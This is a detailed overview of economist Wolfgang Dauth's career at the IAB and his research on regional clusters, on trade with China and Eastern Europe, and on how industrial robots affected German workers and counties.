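# Wolfgang Dauth: the career and research of a German labor economist

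## Studies and doctorate in Nuremberg, 2003 to 2012

Wolfgang Dauth is a German labor economist who heads the research department "Regional Labour Markets" at the Institute for Employment Research (IAB) in Nuremberg and is Professor of Regional Labor Economics at the University of Bamberg. His best-known studies, written with Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Südekum and Nicole Woessner, are about how foreign trade and industrial robots affected German jobs. They are relevant to debates about automation because they track actual workers and regions over the years when robots were introduced.

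### The institute and its records

The IAB, the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, opened on 1 April 1967, partly because of worry about automation. According to *Looking back*, the institute's account of its own history, experts at the time feared that automated production would put many people out of work, or at least interrupt working lives in ways nobody had yet seen. At first the staff mainly produced occupational forecasts for the agency's placement and advisory offices. A 1969 law widened the institute's task to laying the scientific groundwork for labor market policy. The institute is publicly funded and pledges scientific independence in its *Mission Statement*. In 2025 it had 237 researchers.

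Since 2003 a Research Data Centre at the IAB has also let outside researchers work with its register data, the job records that employers must file for social security. Each record identifies the worker and workplace and gives the job's start and end dates, occupation and daily wage. The IAB links these records to the employment agency's own files on benefits, job search and training programmes. Schmidtlein, Schmucker and vom Berge (2025), in *Sample of Integrated Labour Market Biographies Regional File (SIAB-R) 1975-2023*, describe a two percent sample that covers 2,012,471 people. The sample starts in 1975 but includes registered jobseekers only from 1997 and people with very small part-time jobs only from 1999. Eastern German jobs appear from 1992, as Stüber, Dauth and Eppelsheimer (2023) explain in *A guide to preparing the sample of integrated labour market biographies*. In his dissertation,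 *Industrial Structure and Regional Employment Dynamics*, Dauth (2012) calls the employers' reports highly reliable because the state also uses them to calculate pensions.

The records also leave out civil servants and the self-employed, who fall outside the reporting system, as Dorner, Heining, Jacobebbinghaus and colleagues (2010) point out in *The Sample of Integrated Labour Market Biographies*. Wages are recorded only up to the ceiling for social security contributions, so researchers have to estimate what top earners make above it. The files contain nothing on how productive a workplace is or what equipment it uses, so a study of robots needs another source for its robot data.

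Much of Dauth's work compares Germany's roughly 400 counties, treating each as a local labor market, the area within which most people live and work. This makes sense only if people are slow to move. If everyone who lost a job in one county immediately left for another, the damage would spread across the country and the comparison would not reveal it. Germans have traditionally moved between regions less than Americans do, and German regions differ widely. Dauth reports that in March 2012, Bremerhaven had the highest unemployment rate in western Germany, at 16.6 percent, and Eichstätt the lowest, at 1.4 percent, roughly the gap between Spain and Austria. Manufacturing employed 1.9 percent of workers in Potsdam and 57.9 percent in Tuttlingen. Counties only approximate local labor markets because many people commute across their borders, so Dauth sometimes repeats a calculation for larger areas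 that follow commuting patterns.

### Student, scholarship holder, junior researcher

Dauth studied economics at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg from 2003 to 2008, according to the IAB's online biography, *Professor Wolfgang Dauth*. He then won a scholarship in the doctoral programme that the IAB and the university run together. The programme now offers up to seven scholarships a year, according to the IAB's *Graduate Programme (GradAB)*. While on the scholarship, he also worked at the IAB as a junior researcher in its regional research network and in "Regional Labour Markets", the department he now heads.

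His first supervisor was Regina Riphahn, whom he thanks in the preface for sharing her experience of empirical research. The second was Uwe Blien, whom he calls an outstanding mentor. Two chapters of the dissertation start from a model of local job growth that Blien had published with Südekum and Katja Wolf in 2006.

Dauth also worked with Blien, Schank and Schnabel on the wage curve, the observation that pay tends to be lower in regions where unemployment is higher. They examined it under different systems of collective bargaining in a 2009 discussion paper and a 2013 journal article. In 2009 he and nine co-authors also published an evaluation of Austria's active labor market policy, measures such as training that aim to bring unemployed people back to work. He wrote another paper on this subject with Hujer and Wolf in 2010. Both Austrian studies covered effects on the economy as a whole,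 while many evaluations cover only the participants.

In the summer of 2011 he spent two months as a visiting scholar at the Harvard Kennedy School, at the invitation of William Kerr and Edward Glaeser. Kerr and Glaeser had published a 2010 study with Glenn Ellison on why different industries settle near one another, and Dauth was working on a related problem. He passed his last doctoral examination on 27 June 2012; the IAB dates the doctorate to July.

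### The question of the dissertation

Dauth wanted to know how an area's existing industries affect job growth there. He started from the observation that firms and workers could save money by leaving dense places, where wages and rents are higher. Cities would empty out if only prices mattered, so something must make up for the higher costs.

The usual answer goes back to the economist Alfred Marshall, who saw several advantages for firms in locating near related firms. Specialized suppliers have enough customers to set up nearby. Employers who need a particular skill and workers who have it find each other more easily, and someone who loses a job at one firm may find another in the same area. Ideas also spread faster among people who meet.

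By 2012 economists broadly agreed that such neighborhoods raise productivity. It was much less clear whether they also create jobs, because a more productive firm can serve its existing customers with fewer people. Employment grows only if demand for the product grows enough. Two well-known American studies from the 1990s had used nearly the same model but reached different results. Glaeser and colleagues found that having many firms of one industry in one place did not benefit job growth, while Henderson and colleagues found that it did.

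### Do clusters keep growing?

In chapter 2 Dauth approaches the problem through persistence. Suppose a new plant adds one percent to an industry's jobs in a county. If the neighboring firms benefit, some further growth should follow, and more of it where the industry clusters. Blien, Südekum and Wolf had measured how strongly one year's growth carries over into the next, but their model imposed the same carry-over on every place and industry. It could not separate the benefit of a cluster from ordinary inertia. Dauth let the two differ:

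growth this year = α₁ × growth last year + α₂ × λ × growth last year + other influences

Growth is the change in the logarithm of employment in one industry in one county. The marker λ is 1 for a cluster and 0 otherwise, so α₂ measures the extra persistence in clusters. The other influences include the industry's growth in the rest of the country, the size and diversity of the regional economy, the share of workers in firms with fewer than 20 employees, the share of workers with a degree, and conditions in neighboring counties.

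He added up the register records by workplace, and then by industry and county. The resulting data covered 191 industries in 326 western German counties from 1989 to 2006, with nearly 680,000 observations. He left out eastern Germany, where the economy was in transition and heavily subsidized for most of the period.

He tried two definitions of a cluster. One used an index by Ellison and Glaeser, which compares an industry's geographic spread with a random scatter and corrects for industries that look concentrated only because they consist of a few big plants. By this measure, 101 of the 191 industries were more concentrated in 2006 than chance would explain, but only 21 passed the threshold for substantial concentration. The index describes an industry as a whole and does not identify where it is concentrated.

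For that he used a cluster index by Sternberg and Litzenberger. It multiplies three ratios for each industry in each county: the industry's workers per inhabitant, its workers per unit of land, and its workplaces per worker, each relative to the national figure. Dauth set the threshold at 64, the score of an industry with four times the national figure on all three ratios (4 × 4 × 4). Only 3.4 percent of local industries exceeded it. Coke ovens in Bottrop, fish processing in Bremerhaven, shoes in Pirmasens and watches in Pforzheim had the highest scores.

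Lasting differences between places affect both this year's employment and last year's, which distorts a simple comparison of the two. To correct for this, Dauth used a standard method by Blundell and Bond, in which older employment figures stand in for the recent ones.

The two definitions gave different results. Belonging to a nationally concentrated industry made no difference to persistence (an extra 0.002, statistically indistinguishable from zero), but persistence was higher in actual local clusters, where the carry-over was 0.792, compared with 0.748 elsewhere. Because the difference compounds, a one percent shock eventually raises employment by 1 / (1 − 0.748), or about 3.97 percent, outside a cluster and by 1 / (1 − 0.792), or about 4.81 percent, inside one. Since the carry-over stays well below 1, growth fades out in both cases, and nothing in the estimates suggests that an ordinary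 German cluster will see self-sustaining growth like Silicon Valley's.

The estimate of 0.044 held when Dauth moved the threshold from 64 down to 27 or up to 125, but it shrank a good deal when he replaced the 326 counties with 112 larger commuting regions. He attributes this to small clusters being hidden within large areas, which is plausible but also means that the size of the effect depends on where one draws the borders. A standard test also rejected the validity of the older values he used as stand-ins. Dauth suspected that the test rejects too readily in very large samples, and the rejection disappeared when he deleted part of the data at random. That is only partly reassuring, because any test is less likely to reject in a smaller sample. He also concedes that many clusters are in cities, so some of the effect may come from city life in general, and that productivity data would have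 allowed a more direct test. An early version of the chapter won a prize for doctoral students at a regional science meeting in Austria, and the journal *Papers in Regional Science* published the study.

### Which neighbors help, and how

Suppliers, skilled workers and ideas, the advantages Marshall saw in clusters, all lead to the same outcome, so an effect of clusters does not show which of them caused it. In chapter 3 Dauth tried to separate them by looking at spillovers between different industries. A car maker and an aircraft maker sell each other little, but they may hire the same engineers. If employment in the two industries moves together, the supply chain is unlikely to be the reason.

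He took 55 industries in the ten largest urban areas of western Germany, among them the Ruhr district, Hamburg and Munich, from 1989 to 2008. The method comes from spatial statistics, where analysts let each region depend on its neighbors and give nearby regions more weight. Dauth replaced geographic distance with economic distance:

employment now = ρ × W × employment now in the area's other industries + φ × employment last year + other influences

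The grid of weights, W, records how closely each pair of industries is connected, and ρ shows whether growth spreads through those connections. He built two versions of W from the national table of what industries buy from one another, and two from records of people who changed industry between 1999 and 2006. Of the latter two, one used moves by scientists and engineers to represent the spread of knowledge, and the other used moves by other skilled staff below management to represent the shared labor pool. In all four versions, he gave more weight to industries that employ more people in the area.

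| Connection | Evidence for it | ρ, ten areas | ρ, five largest areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth among an industry's suppliers | National input-output table, 2006 | 0.342 | 0.591 |
| Growth among its customers | The same table, read the other way | 0.671 | 1.605 |
| Shared skilled workers | About 19.3 million job moves | 0.427 | 0.768 |
| Shared knowledge | About 868,000 moves by scientists and engineers | 0.184 | 0.390 |

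All four connections were positive, although in the ten areas the one for knowledge was barely significant, even at the loosest usual threshold. Dauth set aside the largest, the one for customers, because when car production grows, car makers order more parts and their suppliers hire, which does not show a benefit from being close. Of the remaining three, the connection for the shared labor pool was the strongest.

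As an example, he calculated the effects among seven machinery-related industries in Munich. Excluding customer links, one percent growth in one of these industries raised employment in another by about 0.026 percent in the long run, averaged over the statistically significant pairs. The largest such effect was 0.199 percent, from communications equipment to office machinery and computers.

The evidence that growth passes between related industries is stronger than the evidence for how the reasons rank. The estimator could handle only one version of W at a time, so each estimate may include some of the influence of the other connections. The measures for skilled workers and for knowledge, for example, had a correlation of 0.89. Dauth says it is hard to tell whether the coefficients differ, and Ellison, Glaeser and Kerr had found all three of Marshall's forces to be about equally strong in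 the United States. When Dauth allowed growth to spill over between the ten areas as well as within them, none of the connections remained significant. He concluded that the effects fade quickly beyond a region's borders. But when he looked only at links between the six areas that border on one another, customers and shared workers did show an effect, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

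Dauth drew cautious advice for regional planners from the two chapters. A new plant is likely to do more for local employment near similar plants than alone on a greenfield site, but relying on a single industry is risky for a region, and a set of related industries is safer. He suspected that the persistence he had found also applied to bad shocks, which could last longer in a cluster. His example was Schweinfurt, where about half of all workers made ball bearings when that industry declined in the 1990s. The whole region fell into crisis because there was too little other industry to employ them. The dissertation's fourth chapter, which came from a joint project with Südekum and Findeisen, examines one possible source of such shocks, trade with China and Eastern Europe.

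## Measuring what trade did to German regions, 2011 to 2014

The trade chapter of the dissertation was an early version of *The Rise of the East and the Far East*, which Dauth, Findeisen and Südekum published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2014. By November 2025, EconPapers listed 440 citations of it. "The East" here means China and 21 formerly socialist countries, from Poland to Uzbekistan.

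Jens Südekum earned his doctorate in Göttingen in 2003 with a dissertation on regional disparities within the European Union and then worked at the IAB, according to its profile, *Professor Jens Südekum*. He taught in Konstanz from October 2003 and at the University of Duisburg-Essen from 2007. He has been Professor of International Economics at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf since April 2014, according to the university's page, *Prof. Dr. Jens Südekum*. In 2025 he also became Finance Minister Lars Klingbeil's personal representative for macroeconomic development, a role the university's announcement, *Jens Südekum becomes personal advisor to Finance Minister Klingbeil*, describes as honorary and independent of the ministry.

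Sebastian Findeisen studied in Konstanz from 2003 to 2008, which covered most of the time Südekum taught there, and in 2008 the two published a paper on industry turnover in German cities. He was still working on his doctorate in Zurich when the first drafts of the trade study appeared. He finished the doctorate in 2013 and worked in Mannheim from 2014 to 2019, according to his CV (Findeisen 2023). He has been a professor in Konstanz since 2019 and a fellow of the research institute RFBerlin since August 2025, according to the institute's page, *Sebastian Findeisen*.

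### The American result

The three economists adapted a method that Autor, Dorn and Hanson had developed for the United States in *The China Syndrome* (2013). American imports from China grew from 26 billion dollars in 1991 to 330 billion in 2007. Autor and his colleagues divided the US mainland into 722 commuting zones and compared them by how strongly their industries competed with these imports. The more exposed zones lost more manufacturing jobs, unemployment rose there, and more people drew disability benefits. *The China Syndrome* attributed a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition.

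They mostly left exports aside, because the United States sold China only 57 billion dollars' worth of goods in 2007. But in their model, exports can matter a great deal. If trade is balanced, export regions may gain as many jobs as import regions lose, leaving national demand for workers unchanged.

Germany was a good place to look for such gains. In 2008 it imported goods worth about 157 billion euros from the East and exported goods worth about 164 billion, according to the first draft by Dauth, Findeisen and Südekum (2012). After adjusting for inflation, both figures were at least ten times their 1988 levels.

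### A county's exposure to trade

No statistics show how many Chinese shirts or Czech car parts compete with the products of a particular German county. In the December 2013 version of the article, Dauth, Findeisen and Südekum (2013) therefore inferred each county's import exposure from its industries:

import exposureᵢ = Σⱼ (Eᵢⱼ / Eⱼ) × (ΔImⱼ / Eᵢ)

Eᵢⱼ is the number of people working in industry j in county i at the start of a decade, and Eⱼ is the number working in that industry nationwide, so the first fraction is the county's share of the industry's workers. ΔImⱼ is the growth over the decade in German imports of that industry's goods from the East, in 2005 euros. Eᵢ is the county's manufacturing employment, and Σ adds up the results for 101 manufacturing industries. Economists call this a shift-share measure because it distributes a national change, the shift, according to local shares.

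Export exposure uses the same formula, with the growth of German exports to the East in place of ΔImⱼ. Counties with many textile mills have high import exposure, while counties with many machine builders have high export exposure. Many counties score high on both because Germany and Eastern Europe sell each other cars and car parts.

Suppose a county has 10,000 manufacturing workers and 2 percent of Germany's textile jobs, and German textile imports from the East rise by 1 billion euros over ten years. The county's share of the increase is 20 million euros, or 2,000 euros per worker. By the study's main estimate, each 1,000 euros of import exposure lowers manufacturing employment by 0.19 percentage points of the working-age population. The predicted fall is therefore 0.38 points, or about 230 jobs if the county has 60,000 residents of working age.

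The example uses the definition in the article's text, but the article's reported figures appear to have been calculated by dividing by all workers, as Autor and colleagues did. Between 1998 and 2008, import exposure rose by an average of 3,751 euros per worker across regions, but by 13,188 euros for the average manufacturing worker. If the invented county had 40,000 workers in all, its exposure would be 500 euros and the predicted fall about 0.1 points.

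### Other countries' trade as an instrument

Directly comparing trade exposure with job growth would be misleading. If Germans started buying more furniture, furniture imports and jobs at German furniture makers could both rise, and the imports would look harmless. If German engineers designed a better car, exports and jobs would both grow even if nothing had changed in the East.

Dauth and colleagues wanted to isolate the part of trade growth that came from changes in the East. When Polish or Chinese factories become more productive, they sell more to every rich country, and as people there become richer, they also buy more from those countries. The team therefore used eight other countries' trade with the East as an instrumental variable, an outside source of variation that helps to distinguish cause from correlation. The countries were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore,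 Sweden and the United Kingdom.

For each industry, they added up the growth in these countries' imports from the East. They distributed it across German counties with the same kind of formula, but used employment figures from ten years earlier, in case firms had already adjusted to the trade they expected. They did the same for exports. They then estimated how well these artificial exposures predicted the German ones. Finally, they compared job growth with only the part of the German exposures that the artificial ones predicted.

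The team excluded Germany's neighbors and all members of the euro area. The economies of neighbors such as France and Austria often rise and fall with Germany's, so using their trade would bring back the coincidences that the method is meant to remove. Countries that share a currency also cannot adjust their exchange rates with one another, so a shock in one of them is more likely to affect German regions directly. The team also excluded the United States because it is so important to the world economy.

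For the method to work, the eight countries' trade must predict German exposure, and it does, with test statistics of about 16 for imports and 22 for exports, where 10 is the usual minimum. Their trade must also have no connection with jobs in German counties except through the rise of the East, which no test can prove. Autor and colleagues describe one way this second condition could fail. If new machines replaced workers in labor-intensive industries in all rich countries at once, these industries might shrink everywhere and imports might then fill the gap. Job losses caused by automation would then be counted as effects of trade. Autor and colleagues thought China's own reforms and rapid productivity growth were a more likely cause of its export boom, but they could not rule out the automation explanation.

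The estimates barely changed when the German team dropped the United Kingdom, the largest trading partner among the eight countries, or added the United States.

### Gains and losses

The data covered 326 western counties from 1988 to 1998 and all 413 counties from 1998 to 2008, for a total of 739 observations. The team compared counties within the same broad part of Germany and the same decade. They also accounted for how many people worked in car making and other tradable industries at the start, and for the shares of graduates, foreigners, women and routine jobs.

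| Ten-year change in the county | Per 1,000 euros of import exposure | Per 1,000 euros of export exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs, in points of the working-age population | −0.190 | +0.399 |
| Other jobs, in points | −0.131 | +0.227 |
| All jobs, in points | −0.320 | +0.626 |
| Registered unemployed, in points | No clear effect | −0.096 |
| Median wage, in percent | No clear effect | +0.108 |

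The effect of exports on manufacturing is less certain than the effect of imports. The export estimate has a standard error of 0.21 and is significant only at the 10 percent level. The estimate for net exposure (exports minus imports) is more precise, at 0.237 with a standard error of 0.09.

Outside manufacturing, the effects were almost entirely in business services, including agencies that supply factories with temporary staff. Import competition cost jobs but did not raise unemployment. Dauth and colleagues suggest this is because some people stopped looking for work, while others kept their jobs on reduced hours or entered training programmes and so did not count as unemployed.

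The article also reports results for individual manufacturing workers. The average growth in exports over the two decades lengthened their expected time in employment by 105 days. The average growth in imports shortened it by about 22 days based on the published coefficient, although the article's text gives 28.

### How well the estimates hold up

Some industries may already have been shrinking before the East opened up, so that imports merely replaced what Germany no longer made. To check this, the team tested whether trade exposure from 1988 to 2008 predicted job growth from 1978 to 1988, before the trade took place. It should not have, and the estimate of 0.093 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But it was still about two fifths of the main estimate for net exposure, too large to dismiss. Much of it came from Groß-Gerau, Fürth and Ulm, where a major employer had declined in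 the 1980s. Without these three places, the estimate fell to 0.043 and the main result hardly changed.

Eastern Germany could also have distorted the results, because much of its industry collapsed after reunification for reasons that had little to do with this trade. When the team left out the east, both effects became stronger (−0.255 for imports and +0.428 for exports). They also repeated the calculation for 147 larger areas based on commuting and got −0.234 and +0.367, so the result does not depend on treating each county as a separate labor market.

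The standard errors are more open to doubt. They allow for similarities between neighboring counties, but two car-making regions at opposite ends of the country also experience the same shocks. The team's later work deals with this problem.

### From counties to the whole country

Over the two decades, average export exposure rose by 7,060 euros per worker and import exposure by 6,147 euros. Multiplying these increases by their estimated effects implies that exports added 2.82 percentage points to manufacturing's share of the working-age population and imports took away 1.17, a net gain of 1.65 points. The share still fell from about 16 to 12 percent, so trade with the East only slowed the decline of German manufacturing.

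That calculation attributes all the growth in trade to the rise of the East. Using a method from Autor and colleagues, the team estimated that the East's rise explained only 43.3 percent of the growth in exports and 53.8 percent of the growth in imports. On this more cautious basis, the net gain was 0.595 points, or about 305,000 manufacturing jobs. The same calculation for the whole economy gave 442,000 full-time equivalent jobs, down from 493,000 in the 2012 draft.

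Estimating a national total from differences between regions also requires assuming that trade had no effect on counties with no exposure. Suppose exports create 100 jobs in county A, but 40 of them go to people who leave jobs in unexposed county B and are not replaced. The gap between the counties grows by 140 jobs, although the country has gained only 60. The comparison can also understate the benefit, if A's workers spend their wages on goods made in B and so create jobs there. It misses anything that affects every county equally, such as cheaper consumer goods.

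Dauth and colleagues found no clear population shifts between counties, which makes large errors from migration less likely. Their estimates were too imprecise to rule out small shifts, however. The evidence that export regions did better than import regions is therefore stronger than the evidence for 442,000 additional jobs.

### Why Eastern Europe mattered more than China

The team also estimated the effects of the two trading partners separately, finding 0.874 for net exposure to Eastern Europe and 0.080 for net exposure to China, which was indistinguishable from zero. They attribute the difference to what Germany was already making in 1988. China's exports grew most in goods that Germany already tended to import, such as textiles. As Chinese clothing and fabrics arrived, German textile imports from Italy, Greece and Turkey fell, so many of the lost jobs were probably in those countries.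 Eastern Europe's exports grew most in goods that Germany itself exported. Imports of iron, steel and car parts displaced German workers, but German exports in the same industries grew even more.

The team calls this evidence suggestive, which seems right. The estimate for exports to China alone, 0.536 with a standard error of 0.93, is too imprecise to show whether these exports created jobs. Largely the same counties could sell to China and to Eastern Europe, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

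Trade with Eastern Europe might also have grown because German firms moved parts of their production there, in which case the cause would lie partly in Germany. When the team looked only at finished goods, where this should matter less, the effect of Eastern Europe became larger. The effect fell by only about 10 percent when they left out cars and car parts. In the 2012 draft, however, leaving out the car industry or its main suppliers had greatly reduced the separate import and export effects for the whole East, so the result may depend on cars more than the later test suggests.

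Converted to the same units, Autor and colleagues' estimate for Chinese imports in the United States was −0.786, about five times the German estimate of −0.149. The same explanation accounts for the difference, since Chinese goods replaced domestic production much more directly in the United States. The country also had little export growth to make up for the losses, which were estimated at more than 1.5 million manufacturing jobs.

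### Newer competition from China

In a January 2017 column, the three economists restated their conclusion that trade with China and Eastern Europe had not sped up the decline of manufacturing and that exports had stabilized industrial jobs. DeLong (2017) recommended the column in *Should-Read*.

Germany's trade deficit with China has since widened, reaching a record 87 billion euros in 2025, 20 billion more than the year before, according to *Germany's China Shock* (2026) in *IP Quarterly*. Poland and Italy now buy more from Germany than China does. In *Germany's China Shock Revisited*, Rhodium Group puts German exports to China at 81.8 billion euros in 2025, 23 percent below their 2022 peak, and expects the decline to last. Chinese firms have become competitive in Germany's core industries, Beijing is trying to replace imports, and large German companies increasingly produce in China for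 the Chinese market.

In a May 2026 study for the think tank Centre for European Reform, Tordoir and Setser argue that German makers of cars, machinery, chemicals and aircraft are losing ground in China, in other foreign markets and at home. Euronews (2026) reports that they see the decline of America's industrial heartlands in the 2000s as a warning for Germany. *Germany*, by the research institute MERICS, also lists cars and machinery, along with green technology, among the industries under strong pressure.

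None of this contradicts the estimates for 1988 to 2008, but it undermines the reasons for expecting the same result again. Chinese imports did little harm then because Germany had largely stopped making the goods China sold, but they now compete with Germany's main products. Imports from Eastern Europe also competed with such products and eliminated jobs, but growing exports to the same countries more than made up for the losses. German exports to China are now shrinking. Trade figures alone are not enough to estimate how many jobs are at risk, because part of the fall in exports comes from German firms building in China what they used to ship there.

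## Following workers through trade and robots, 2014 to 2021

In October 2014 Dauth accepted a junior professorship, a fixed-term post for early-career academics, at the University of Würzburg. Its field was empirical research on regions and foreign trade, according to *Personalia*, the staff chapter of the IAB's annual report. He continued his research at the IAB, and his World Economic Forum author profile, *Wolfgang Dauth*, lists both affiliations. Also in 2014, he spent several weeks as a visiting researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. David Autor, whose method the trade study had adapted, is a professor there.

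The 2014 article had mainly compared counties. A county's job total does not show whether the people who lost work in a textile mill later found it at a machine builder. Average wages can also mislead, because they rise when the worst-paid workers lose their jobs. Dauth, Findeisen and Südekum therefore obtained a grant from the German Research Foundation (DFG) to follow individuals from 2014 to 2022. The DFG's project description, *The causal impact of trade integration on individual workers*, starts from the observation that jobs last longer in exporting industries. The three wanted to know whether this was because successful exporters kept their staff. They also planned to examine whether trade or technology had done more to widen wage inequality, and whether workers moved away from regions that trade had hurt.

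### Ten years of earnings

The project's main result was *Adjusting to Globalization in Germany* (2021), a study of 2.4 million manufacturing workers by Dauth, Findeisen and Südekum. They used a 30 percent sample of the register data and selected people aged 22 to 54 who worked full time in manufacturing in 1990 or 2000 and had at least two years' tenure. They divided each person's total earnings over the following ten years by that person's earnings in the starting year.

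The team now measured exposure by the worker's initial industry instead of the county. For each of 93 industries, they expressed the ten-year growth in trade with the East as a percentage of the industry's wage bill. They again used other countries' trade as the instrument and controlled for age, education, tenure, earlier pay, plant size and commuting area.

| Where the worker earned the money | Effect of import exposure | Effect of export exposure |
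|---|---|---|
| Original workplace | −0.55 | +0.35 |
| Another workplace in the same industry | −0.12 | +0.30 |
| Another manufacturing industry | +0.11 | +0.03 |
| Outside manufacturing | +0.44 | −0.16 |
| All jobs together | −0.10 | +0.52 |

The figures are percentages of one year's starting pay, added up over ten years, for each percentage point of exposure. In the 1990s, a worker at the 75th percentile of export exposure earned 3,990 euros more over the decade than one at the 25th percentile. In the 2000s, the difference was 7,865 euros. A worker at the 75th percentile of import exposure earned 1,085 euros less than one at the 25th over the 1990s and 1,206 euros less over the 2000s, or little more than 100 euros a year.

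Workers' total loss from imports was small, but they lost more than five times as much at their original workplace and made up about four fifths of that loss outside manufacturing. Few moved into other factories, even though German exporters were growing at the time. Workers gained from exports whether they stayed with their employer or moved to a competitor.

### Who gained and who lost

The team compared workers by skill using existing estimates of how much each person tended to earn regardless of employer. The top third gained 1.90 per point of export exposure, nearly four times the average, while the bottom third lost 0.86. Import competition cost all three groups about the same at their original workplace. The top third more than made up for this loss elsewhere, for a net gain of 0.26, but the bottom third had a net loss of 0.51.

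Losses from import competition also depended on the employer. Some plants pay everyone more than other plants would pay the same people, and workers who started in the best-paying third of plants lost the most. Their earnings at the original workplace fell by 1.35 per point, compared with 0.26 for workers in the lowest-paying third. Many found new jobs but lost the old plant's pay premium.

The team also studied mass layoffs, in which a plant with at least 50 employees and a previously stable workforce cut at least 30 percent of its jobs within a year. They paired each laid-off worker with a similar person who had kept their job and compared the two over the next five years. Workers laid off from television and radio manufacturing, which faced strong import competition, still earned much less than their counterparts after five years, while those laid off from special-purpose machine building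 had roughly caught up.

Across all industries, however, the team at first found no relationship between import competition and the earnings workers lost after a layoff. One emerged only when they excluded the computer industry, which accounted for 4,194 of the 151,711 laid-off workers. In the remaining industries, workers at the 75th percentile of import exposure lost 5 to 6 percentage points more of their earnings in each of the five years than those at the 25th. Dauth and colleagues argue that computer makers' staff had skills that were in demand in other industries, and these workers' earnings indeed never fell significantly below those of their counterparts. The explanation is plausible, but the result is fragile because it appeared only after the team excluded under 3 percent of the workers. Import competition also did not make mass layoffs more frequent.

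### Young people and the decline of manufacturing

All of these people already worked in manufacturing, but the sector also shrinks when fewer people start there. In *Trade and manufacturing jobs in Germany*, Dauth, Findeisen and Südekum (2017) found that the national shift from manufacturing to services came entirely from young people starting work and people returning after a period without a job. Import competition contributed by diverting newcomers into services for their first job.

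This can be reconciled with the finding that workers made up their losses outside manufacturing, because the 2017 paper explains a net national change, while the 2021 paper compares workers in more and less exposed industries. Imports can push some factory workers into services while other workers move from services into manufacturing.

### Predicting where the robots went

The difference between newcomers and established workers also became central to the group's work on robots. Nicole Woessner joined the three as a co-author for this project, from the first draft in 2017 to the published article. Like Südekum, she worked at the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics, part of Heinrich Heine University.

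*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) followed the design of a study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who had found that robots reduced employment and wages in the United States. Germany was an interesting comparison because it used far more robots per worker.

The team took its robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics, which surveys robot suppliers every year. The federation counts machines that work without an operator and can be reprogrammed for different tasks, such as welding, painting or packaging, so it excludes conveyor belts. The figures cover 25 industries, 20 of them in manufacturing, but do not show where in Germany the robots are.

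The team therefore calculated each county's predicted robot exposure with a shift-share measure like the one for trade. For example, German car makers added slightly more than 100 robots per 1,000 workers between 1994 and 2014, so a county with a tenth of its workers in car making had a predicted increase of slightly more than 10 robots per 1,000 workers from that industry. The predicted increase from all industries averaged 4.6 across 402 counties and was between 1.4 and 4.5 in the middle half of them. It was highest in Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen, BMW and Audi build cars.

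The team used the growth of robots in Spain, Finland, France, Italy, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom as the instrument. This was less cautious than the trade study, which had excluded Germany's neighbors and the euro area. A slump in European car sales, for example, could reduce both robot purchases in France and jobs in Germany. A standard test showed no inconsistency among the seven countries' figures, but it cannot detect a distortion they all share.

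### Factory jobs and service jobs

The team estimated how employment changed over the twenty years for each additional predicted robot per 1,000 workers. They accounted for each county's initial mix of industries and workers, its trade with the East, and its exposure to investment in computers and communications equipment.

| Jobs in the county | Change, in percent | Conventional standard error | Corrected standard error |
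|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | +0.07 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Manufacturing | −0.47 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Outside manufacturing | +0.72 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

The loss in manufacturing jobs is the displacement effect, in which robots take over tasks and factories need fewer people. The gain elsewhere is the reallocation effect, which in these estimates was large enough to offset the manufacturing loss. Manufacturing employment differs by about 1.4 percent between counties at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure.

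The corrected standard errors are a response to a 2019 paper by Rodrigo Adão, Michal Kolesár and Eduardo Morales on shift-share studies. The 2014 trade study's standard errors ignored the shocks that distant counties with similar industries share. With 402 counties but only 25 industries, treating such counties as independent can make an estimate look much more certain than it is. The correction links counties according to how similar their industries are, and a further adjustment allows for the small number of industries. Kolesár advised the robot team on adapting the method.

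The factory loss and the service gain are both statistically significant with conventional standard errors, but with the corrected ones each estimate is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero, which is not significant even at the 10 percent level. The article still describes the displacement effect as significant, which is true of some versions of the calculation but not of the one with all the controls.

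The total effect is close to zero in every version. Its corrected standard error gives a range of roughly −0.3 to +0.4 percent per predicted robot, or between a loss of 0.9 percent of all jobs and a gain of 1.3 percent for the same two counties. The study is therefore good evidence against large local job losses from robots, but it cannot rule out moderate ones.

The trade study of individual workers did not use this correction. It measured exposure by industry but calculated standard errors as if car workers in Wolfsburg and car workers in Ingolstadt were unrelated groups. Its estimates may be less certain than they look, especially the small effect of imports.

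### Where the service jobs came from

Nearly all of the gain outside manufacturing was in business services, such as information technology, cleaning and security. Dauth and colleagues suggest that factories with robots produced more and bought more from local firms. They also mention outsourcing, which would change the meaning of the result. If a car maker hires a contractor to take over its cleaning, the statistics show a lost factory job and a new service job, even though the same person may be doing the work.

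The team also separated robots in the car industry from all others. Both groups had about the same effect on factory jobs (−0.44 and −0.47), but only the car industry robots came with a clear rise in service jobs (0.71, compared with 0.07 for the others). Worldwide demand for German cars in those years may therefore explain much of the offset.

Earlier trends support the finding of manufacturing job losses better than the finding of service job gains. In western Germany, the counties that later had high robot exposure tended to gain manufacturing jobs between 1984 and 1994, so their later losses did not continue an earlier decline. But their service employment had also been growing faster. Accounting for that earlier growth reduced the estimated service gain in the west from 0.68 to 0.54.

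*German Robots* (2017), the first draft of the study by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, estimated that each robot displaced two manufacturing jobs. That came to about 275,000 jobs, or 23 percent of the decline in German manufacturing employment from 1994 to 2014. The estimate in the 2021 article is 1.7 jobs per robot, though it is still 2.0 when the calculation leaves out computer investment. Given the standard errors, the 2017 and 2021 estimates are practically the same.

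### Newcomers and established workers

The team used the register data to split the factory loss of 0.47 by what each person had been doing in 1994. More than half of it, 0.25, was due to young people who entered the labor market later and did not start in manufacturing. Established factory workers accounted for only 0.08. Fewer of them moved to other factories, but more stayed at their original plant, and this increase is statistically significant even with the corrected standard error. Newcomers also made up most of the growth in services, so few people moved straight from a factory job to a service job because of robots.

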